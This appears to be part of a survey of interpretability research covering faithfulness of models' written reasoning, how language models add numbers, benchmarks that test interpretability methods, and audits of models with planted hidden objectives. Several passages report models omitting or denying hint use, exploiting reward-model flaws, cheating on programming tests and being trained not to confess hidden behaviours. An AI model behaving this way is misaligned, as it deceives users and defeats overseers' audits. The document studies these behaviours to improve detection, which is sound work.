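In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind accepts that models keep some intermediate results in a kind of working memory. He has no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain and is not convinced of every detail. He and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. In questions that required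 two facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so these tests did not show that the model used the intermediate concept. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda suggests that his group may have made errors or the model may be less capable. Until others reproduce the reasoning results, the strongest evidence for them comes from Anthropic's own models.

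### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers often treat this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. The text can be part of the mechanism, unlike an explanation given afterwards, because the model reads each line when it writes the next. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues measured how often the written reasoning changed a model's final answer. It changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight tests, and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

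When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space in Sonnet 4.5, the model lost much less accuracy on school maths problems if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps replaced intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to hold internally.

Even reasoning that a model uses may leave out something that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

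These figures are corrected for switches that would have happened without the hint, since a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a question has four options, and a model switches to the hinted one in 20% of cases and to either of the other two in 4%. Chance then probably accounts for about 2 of the 20 percentage points, or a tenth of the switches to the hinted option. If the model acknowledges the hint in 27% of all those switches, the corrected figure is 27 ÷ 0.9, or 30%.

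Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint (about 2,060 tokens) than when it acknowledged it (about 1,440), so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

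A model can use a simple hint within a forward pass, without writing anything about it. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing. Their written reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hint. The low figures in Chen's study therefore apply to influences that need little computation, and are weaker evidence about long calculations.

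Contradictory answers can also reveal misleading reasoning when the prompt contains no hints. In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one argument probably didn't reflect how the model reached its answer. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern in 13% of question pairs, DeepSeek R1 in 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning in 0.04%.

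In January 2026 William Walden reported that reasoning models, when asked directly, often denied having used hints, even when they were allowed to use them and their answers showed that they had used them.

An investigator can learn more by editing one step of a model's written reasoning. If the model writes "412 × 4 = 1,648" on the way to 2,884, she can change 1,648 to 1,748 and let the model continue. If the final answer rises by 100, she knows that the model uses that line, but not how it calculated 1,648.

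## A combined case: how language models add numbers

A language model that completes "36 + 59 =" with 95 in a single forward pass could have reached the answer in several ways. It could recall the sum from a table with an entry for every pair of numbers. It could work digit by digit, as children learn to: 6 + 9 is 15, so the last digit is 5 and the 1 is carried, and 3 + 5 + 1 makes the first digit 9. It could estimate the size of the sum and work out the last digit separately, since a number that is about 92 and ends in 5 must be 95. It could represent 36 as a position on a dial and turn the dial by 59. Or it could combine many narrow rules that each make a class of answers more likely, such as odd numbers or numbers in the nineties.

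| Candidate | Likely errors | Memory | Depth | Activations | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of stored sums | any number | 10,000 entries | very little | units tied to single sums | disabling a unit damages one sum |
| Digit-by-digit carrying | 10 too low when the last digits reach 10 | 100 one-digit sums and a carrying rule | the tens wait for the ones | a signal for the carry | changing a last digit can change the tens |
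| Size and last digit in parallel | right last digit, wrong tens | small tables for each | both at once, then combined | separate signals for size and last digit | researchers can disturb either one alone |
| Rotation | 10 too high or too low | a few circles | rotate, then read off | numbers lie on circles | positions on the circles can replace the real activations |
| Narrow rules | wherever the right answer gets too little support | many rules | many rules at once | neurons that respond to ranges or patterns | disabling a rule harms the sums it covers |

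Limits on memory and depth rule out neither a lookup table nor column-by-column addition here. Each answer takes about 8 bits, so a table of all 10,000 sums would take about 80,000 bits, or about 22,000 weights at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured. Carrying across two columns needs only a few sequential steps, well within the depth of any of the models below.

However, a single neuron can't recognise a sum directly. It adds a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total is positive. Suppose it should respond only to sums of 5. Together, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 contain the same four contributions as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive, so the neuron also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step between copying the two numbers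 and recognising their sum.

### Separate paths for size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for the intermediate steps of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the others while the model worked on 36 + 59. They also recorded the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what each feature stood for.

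Some features represented the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. These activated a feature for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9", which favoured sums ending in 5. Other features represented the rough size of the numbers and activated a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which led to "about 92". Together the two paths favoured 95. The model has apparently memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have. It doesn't need to carry, because the size estimate already accounts for the whole of each number.

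The researchers then changed these features in the model itself. Suppressing the features for approximate size impaired the estimate of the sum but not the last-digit path, while suppressing the features for the last digits left the estimate mostly intact. With the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. The same pattern would give 92 with the 9 suppressed, but the model answered 91, and the researchers warn against reading much into such numbers.

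The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 39 + 59 is also 98. A better test would replace the features for "ends in 9" with those for "ends in 0" and leave the features for size unchanged. A model that carries should then answer 86, because 6 + 0 produces no carry. A model that combines "about 92" with a last digit of 6 should answer 96.

The evidence against a table of whole sums is stronger. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a list of references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so the model had to predict 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A stored answer to "36 + 59 =" would not explain why the same feature helps predict the year of a journal volume.

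When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. They traced the sum again within that conversation and found the same features as before. The account correctly included 6 and 9 playing a part, but the model's main features for this sum did not include a carry. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. If so, it would give this account whichever method it used, so the account has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the candidates. The trace is incomplete, because even the largest version of the imitation of the MLPs had an error of about 22%. The missing part could include a carrying step, but the model's account is no reason to think it does.

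### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began by studying how three open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion weights represent numbers. GPT-J got 80.5% of two-digit sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In all three, nine quantities captured most of the information the model used from its activations for a number. These were the number itself and two coordinates on each of four circles, on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a helix.

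To add two numbers on such circles, one adds their angles:

| Circle starts again after | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | it is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is 95 or 195 |

The straight line then rules out 195.

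To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran them on a sum with a different first number and patched in the helix's approximation of the original number's activations. In GPT-J, at the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 on average. Patching in the real activations raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial curve with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, patching in the fitted helix had no effect on the model, so the helix is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

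In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helix for each number to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation the MLPs use to combine the two helices.

A model could also add numbers by adding lengths along the straight line alone, but when the researchers tried this with GPT-J's line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100 right. GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right. Its numbers lie very close to the line, with an R² of 0.997, but a small error in position is enough to change the answer, and the circles help to correct such errors.

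The circles also help explain GPT-J's mistakes. Suppose each circle gives every possible answer a score equal to the cosine of its angle from the right answer. The four scores for the right answer, 95, then add up to 4. The total is 3.81 for 85 and 105, because they are at the same point as 95 on three of the circles, but only 1.12 for 94 and 96. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%.

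A forgotten carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but only if the last digits add up to at least 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that problems that required a carry were not significantly more common among GPT-J's answers that were 10 too low than among its other wrong answers. A forgotten carry also wouldn't explain the answers that were 10 too high.

### A collection of narrow rules

Earlier work on some of the same models seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They argued that the models use neither a single algorithm nor a table of sums, but a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that together favour the right answer.

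In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could recover the answer reliably only at the end of the prompt, and only from about halfway through the network. In each of the 16 later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each of the four basic operations. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when these neurons were active and compared the plots with categories they had defined, such as "the result is within a certain range" or "the first number is even". One neuron, for example, was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, so it contributed to 226 − 68 = 158. They matched 91% of the neurons they examined to at least one category.

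They then disabled every neuron in one category at a time. Before this, the model got about 95% of the test sums right. Disabling a category lowered the model's accuracy by 29% on average for calculations that the category's rule covered, and by less for others. The loss may not have been greater because other rules still supported the right answer. If the model had stored each sum separately, as in a table, we would not expect the damage to follow these categories.

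On the sums the model got wrong, slightly more rule neurons applied than on those it got right, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower. The researchers had expected the model to fail on sums to which too few rules applied.

Training records from Pythia-6.9B give no sign that the rules replaced an earlier table. At every stage tested, from the point where the model became good at arithmetic, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Nanda's small network, by contrast, memorised its training sums before it learned a general method.

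The helix and the rules may largely be two descriptions of the same neurons. A wave that repeats every 10 and peaks at 95 is positive for sums ending in 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. A wave that repeats every 100 and peaks at 95 is positive from 71 to 119, and again from 171. Someone who saw only when such neurons were active would describe them as rules about last digits and ranges. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of such waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave. Other kinds of rules may account for some of the rest. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, some features favoured numbers that start with 9 or 95, which repeating waves don't describe well.

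### Clock and Pizza

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method they found the *Clock* algorithm, after the one that Nanda's small transformer learned for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some of them learned another way to add using circles, which the researchers named *Pizza*.

On a twelve-hour dial, 8 + 6 is 14, which is 2 o'clock. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, 240° and 180°, to get 420°. This is a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

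The Pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between 8 and 6, which lies inside the dial in the direction of 7. For every pair of numbers whose answer is 2, the halfway point lies on the line through 1 and 7. Each other answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from which line the point is on. This method fails for opposite numbers, because their halfway point is the centre of the dial, where all the lines cross. For example, 4 + 10 and 5 + 11 have different answers but the same halfway point.

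The two methods also give the right answer different scores. With *w* as the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* are

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

| Sum with the answer 2 | Clock score of 2 | Pizza score of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

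A real Pizza network makes up for these weak spots by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues limited such a network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

The Clock algorithm adds angles by multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention they had fixed at a constant level. Both learned the task, but internal measurements showed that they computed the answers differently.

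| Measurement | Prediction for Pizza | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| How similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in either number's vector | the same for both, because only the halfway point matters | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| How little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the numbers (0 to 1) | close to 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

In the network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time and tried to predict the scores of all the answers. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%.

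The distance measurement doesn't require access to activations, because the scores are outputs. An outsider couldn't have told the networks apart by their top answers alone, but could have noticed from the scores that one network was less sure when the numbers were far apart on a circle.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that the remainders after division by 7 and 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

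A network can't split 59 in this way because 59 is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, it instead uses groups of numbers that are near each other on a circle. On one of the circles in Zhong's Pizza network, neighbouring numbers differ by 7, so the nearest numbers to 0 are 7, 14, 52 and 45. On another they differ by 20, so the nearest are 20, 40, 39 and 19. If one neuron signals that the answer is 0 or one of the first four numbers, and another that it is 0 or one of the second four, the answer must be 0, the only number in both groups. Real neurons respond to wider groups, so networks need more circles, but the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

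They accept that very different circuits can carry out the abstract algorithm, so the difference between Clock and Pizza remains. One can know that a network narrows down the answer using overlapping groups without knowing which circuit it has, but predicting which sums it will get wrong after losing a circle requires knowing the circuit.

The same question remains open for GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence that it has circles for both numbers and for their sum, but Clock and Pizza both start from circles and can end with a circle for the sum. Nobody has isolated the step in between, so calling GPT-J's method "Clock" goes beyond what their experiments establish.

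### Which candidates remain

| Candidate | Most relevant finding | Verdict for the models studied |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of stored sums | neurons and features respond to whole classes of sums | excluded as the main method, although Haiku seems to recall one-digit sums |
| Digit-by-digit carrying | GPT-J's errors don't follow the carries | unlikely in GPT-J, and no sign of it in Haiku |
| Size and last digit in parallel | suppressing one path in Haiku leaves the other mostly intact | well supported in Haiku |
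| Rotation | the helix can stand in for GPT-J's activations | well supported as a representation; how the sum forms is open |
| Narrow rules | disabling a rule's neurons mainly harms the sums it covers | well supported for neurons; how far the rules are independent is open |

The last three candidates are compatible because rotation describes how a model represents numbers, the two paths describe how information flows through it, and the rules describe when single neurons are active. The circle of 10 provides the last digit, and the line and the circle of 100 provide the size.

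Nikankin and colleagues still disagree with Kantamneni and Tegmark about whether the rules amount to an algorithm. If each rule were independent of the others, a helix fitted to some numbers should be of little use for the rest. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted theirs to 80% of the numbers, and it still worked better than the alternatives on the other 20%. This favours a common organisation, at least in how the model represents the numbers it receives, but it is weaker evidence about the neurons that combine them. Researchers could test those neurons by fitting a wave to each one's activity on some sums and checking whether it predicts the activity on others.

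Even if the rules form an algorithm, several versions of it might pass the same tests, as Méloux and colleagues found for much smaller networks.

### Other models, written steps and calculators

The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, which made far more errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's different type of MLP supports additional methods of adding. The helix also explains how GPT-J divides by 5, multiplies by 1.5 or solves *x* − *a* = 0 less well than it explains how GPT-J adds, so the account of addition doesn't cover all arithmetic even within one model. All the language models in these studies came out between 2021 and 2024, and newer ones may work differently.

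How a model splits numbers into tokens matters too. In GPT-J, Pythia and Llama, 36 is a single token. Google's Gemma 2 9B receives 3 and 6 separately and writes its answer one digit at a time. To answer 36 + 59, it has to produce the 9 of 95 before the 5, so it must already represent, in some form, that 6 + 9 is at least 10. This makes carrying more plausible in such a model. In a 2024 study, Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez trained a one-layer transformer on longer numbers written as separate digits. It worked on the columns in parallel and computed carries, but it had trouble when a carry had to pass through several columns.

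If a model writes out "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before it answers, and uses what it wrote, then carrying is part of how it gets the answer, even if each step relies on recall or rotation. The model would then be correct to say that it used the school method. The studies of single forward passes could still explain how it gets 15 from 6 and 9, but not why it chose these steps or whether it would choose them again. A model that adds correctly may also set up the wrong sum. Štefánik and colleagues report that variants of olympiad problems can systematically mislead models as recent as GPT-5.2.

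A network with a calculator only has to call it, send the right numbers and copy the result. Its typical errors should be miscopied digits and wrong operations, rather than answers that are off by 10. An investigator could test whether the network also adds for itself by making the calculator return 85 for 36 + 59. If the network gives 85 as its answer, it may have no estimate of its own, or it may use the calculator's result regardless. If it regularly flags wrong results and accepts right ones, it must have some way of checking them, which the investigator could look for in its activations.

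## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Researchers have no known-correct description of how GPT-J adds numbers to check their accounts against, but they can try the same methods on a system whose mechanism they already know. If a method recovers that mechanism, they have some reason to trust it on other systems.

Such tests also help investigators estimate likelihood ratios. The examiner with the sealed calculator had to guess how often each design would take more than ten times as long over 3 × 900 as over 900 × 3. If she had 50 calculators of each design, she could test them instead of guessing. If 40 of the adding calculators and 5 of the shifting ones showed the difference, the likelihood ratio would be 8 to 1, as she had assumed. But this result would apply to the sealed calculator only if it resembled the ones she had tested, and such a resemblance is hard to achieve for brains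 and language models.

Tests on random networks and exhaustive searches of tiny networks can show that a method accepts too many explanations. When researchers know a system's mechanism, they can also check whether their explanation of it is correct.

### A microprocessor running three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and a simulation based on this wiring can run games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were behaviours of an animal. In the simulation, they could record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them, which neuroscientists cannot do with the neurons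 of a human brain.

They began with lesions, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors on the chip.) The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and some of these happened to matter for only one game's start-up. From the lesion results, a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong. The shifting calculator's double dissociation was misleading in the same way.

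Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its *tuning curve*, which shows how its activity varies with something in the world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording discuss is directly involved in setting it. These transistors probably just switched at different rates in different stages of the game.

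Analyses of connectivity gave mixed results. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their wiring found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type. Some of the groups made sense, including one of transistors that store digits. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region improves predictions of activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the effect in the other direction, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

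Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time. Some closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The researchers could recognise these signals because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare the patterns with. Researchers who train a probe similarly need to know what to label.

The researchers judged the results inadequate because they knew what a good answer looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses produced this account, and more data would not have helped, because the researchers already had all of it.

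One problem was that each game mixes many computations. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Better theory would also have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for them.

### Whether a chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording anticipate the objection that a small team designed the 6502, whereas brains evolved. They also note that neurons are noisier and far more varied than transistors, and advise caution about generalising from one to the other. But they see little reason to expect their methods to work better on brains, which also contain modules that can change how they respond and rhythms that may act as clocks.

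A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, gives such a reason. Engineers make the levels of a computer independent so that the same software can run on different hardware. A single transistor's activity therefore has little to do with what appears on the screen. In a brain or a neural network, learning adjusts the connections according to how well the whole system performs, which may tie single units more closely to things in the world. The post's example is neurons that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston.

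This is a plausible reason to expect tuning curves to be more informative in brains than in chips. But a neuron's strong response to one person is weak evidence that they are, because transistors also had strong but misleading tuning. Interventions with specific effects are better evidence, and the post mentions experiments that erased particular memories in animals. Still, according to the post, nobody can yet fully explain how a brain or a language model gets from an input to an output.

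The chip is also a fairer test of some tasks than of others. Jonas and Kording tried to discover its organisation, but they remarked that testing a correct guess at the structure would be fairly easy. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tried something like this on the same chip and nine other systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They wrote correct and deliberately broken explanations, then tried more than 30 ways of scoring them.

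Only scores based on interventions reliably separated correct explanations from broken ones, and only when the interventions included the parts that the explanation leaves out, to check that those parts make no difference. Interchange intervention accuracy, which only checks outputs, missed four of six errors that Méloux and colleagues had designed to be hard to detect. A new score that includes interventions on the omitted parts detected all six, and about 30 interventions were enough for most systems. But the researchers supplied the explanations themselves, including the mapping from transistors to logic gates. They warn that someone could still make a wrong explanation pass by choosing a complicated enough mapping.

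### Transformers built to run a known program

A chip differs from a language model in both architecture and origin. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program replaces each number in a list with its rank, counting from 0, so 40, 10, 30 becomes 2, 0, 1. The transformer follows the program by construction, so researchers know its mechanism exactly.

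Méloux and colleagues used this program to measure how many interventions it takes to expose an explanation that is nearly right. Their wrong explanation agreed with the program unless the first number was the smallest, in which case it gave that number the highest rank instead of 0. In a random list of 15 numbers, this happens one time in 15. The number of interventions they needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. More generally, if an explanation fails on a share *p* of inputs, the probability of catching the error in *n* random tests is

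1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an explanation that fails on one input in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 tests to reach a probability of 95%.

Tracr's transformers are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of the space available to them. They never store several features in overlapping combinations of activations, as trained networks often do. A method could therefore work on Tracr's transformers only because they have these properties.

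In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test networks more realistic by training 86 small transformers to carry out known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs, and the other was a simplified version of the circuit for the name task. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and adjusted the weights until each swap had the same effect as the corresponding swap in the intended circuit. They also swapped activations in parts of the network outside that circuit and penalised any resulting change in the output. Without this penalty, a network could pass the other swap tests even if parts outside the circuit contributed to its output.

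The result is a compromise between a compiled network and an ordinary one. In the example that Gupta and colleagues show, the weights were distributed much more like an ordinary trained network's than like Tracr's. But when the researchers set activations to zero, some components outside the planted circuit affected the output. They acknowledge that this may mean the circuits are not entirely accurate, although zeroing is an unreliable intervention.

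They then used 16 of these models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output, did better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components it can switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison had not found a clear difference between the two methods, but it relied mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, which may be wrong.

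Some of the differences may be due to how Gupta and colleagues made the models. Several of the methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an activation. The gradients in these models were very small, possibly because the researchers trained the models until they passed every swap test. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their benchmark will not give accurate results on large models. But a method might fail on the benchmark because of the small gradients, a problem that might not arise in ordinary models. Success is also limited evidence that a method will work on large models, since each benchmark model performs only one task.

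### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In a larger comparison, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included several ordinary language models and a small transformer they had trained to carry out a known circuit for the name task. They used each method to rate every connection in this transformer, then calculated the probability that the method rated a random connection in the circuit above a random one outside it.

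The correct circuits for GPT-2 small and other ordinary models are unknown, so the researchers measured faithfulness instead, by comparing circuits of many sizes with the full model. The table shows some of the methods. "Estimated patching" uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching every connection, which is much faster than patching the connections one by one.

| Method | Planted circuit (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour (0 is perfect) |
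|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimated patching, with activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Estimated patching, with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Estimated patching in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learning which connections to switch off | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Even the best method on the planted circuit ranked nearly one in five pairs of connections in the wrong order. Patching each connection gave the most faithful circuits for GPT-2 small but did worse than random ratings on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran this method on fewer examples because it is so slow, and that it can miss combined effects because it tests each connection separately. The two columns also describe different networks, and there is only one planted circuit. Still, a method's faithfulness on GPT-2 small is evidently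 a poor guide to whether it would find the right connections elsewhere.

Another part of the benchmark tests how well methods can locate a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The models are again ordinary ones, so the variables are hypotheses. Distributed alignment search usually did best. For the answer's position, its IIA in the best layer ranged from 91% to 100% across models. Features from sparse autoencoders were generally no better than single activations, which adds to the doubts about these features.

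Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a 1 during addition. The search scored 35% in Gemma 2 2B, which they consider no better than chance, and 65% in Llama 3.1 8B. These low scores would count against the method if they had planted the variable in the models. In an ordinary model, the variable may be absent or stored in a form that the method misses. The other studies of addition suggest that Llama is more likely than Gemma to lack the variable, because the two models split numbers into tokens differently.

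*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition based on the benchmark. One team improved on distributed alignment search by adding non-linear functions, and the best score in Llama for the variable that records which country a city is in rose from 64% to 79%. Arad and colleagues point to the problem that Sutter and colleagues found with flexible maps, and call for further checks. One such check would be to plant a variable in a model, then look for it both there and in a similar model that lacks it. Other teams produced more faithful circuits, but the published results do not include their methods' scores on the planted circuit.

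### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can also plant a goal or a habit in a large language model and ask others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an *auditing game* of this kind. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that its training had not rewarded. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it predicted reward models would favour.

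Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, questioned the model and searched the training data. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model and did not find the objective. This suggests that fuller access helps, although only one team lacked it. The result does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

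### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat such a game thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour.

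The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It listed ten guesses after a fixed amount of work, and a run succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. An investigator that always included flattery among its guesses would succeed on the flattering models without learning anything from them, so differences in success rate between tools are more informative than the rates themselves.

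| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Other ways of prompting, such as having the model continue a raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

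The best single tool, with a success rate of 58.0%, used only outputs. A helper model wrote the openings of many texts, and the model being tested continued them. Tools that read or change internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the average was 3 to 4 points lower with these tools than without them.

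One model expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs when it could only converse with the model. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the tools that used only outputs.

In other cases the investigator had good evidence and did not use it. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Changing activations to make models more honest caused a different problem. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator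 followed up these false leads.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In the game that Marks and colleagues organised, only the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while in AuditBench the best tools needed neither. One explanation is that these tools recovered some of what the human teams could read in the training data. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may produce similar documents when continuing raw text. This would explain why the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on such models but helped much less with models trained on conversations.

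The investigators also differed. Human researchers can notice a strange feature, search the data for it and design a new experiment. For three of the tools that read internals, Sheshadri and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 readings from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. They found that it often failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis, and they expect more capable investigators to need less help using their tools. AuditBench therefore measures how useful a tool is to a particular investigator, and the internals may contain more information than Claude Haiku 4.5 could extract.

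The models in both studies may also be easier to investigate than a model that acquired a bad habit by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training leaves readable traces in activations. The hardest quarter of their models had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool raised the success rate by more than about 2 points.

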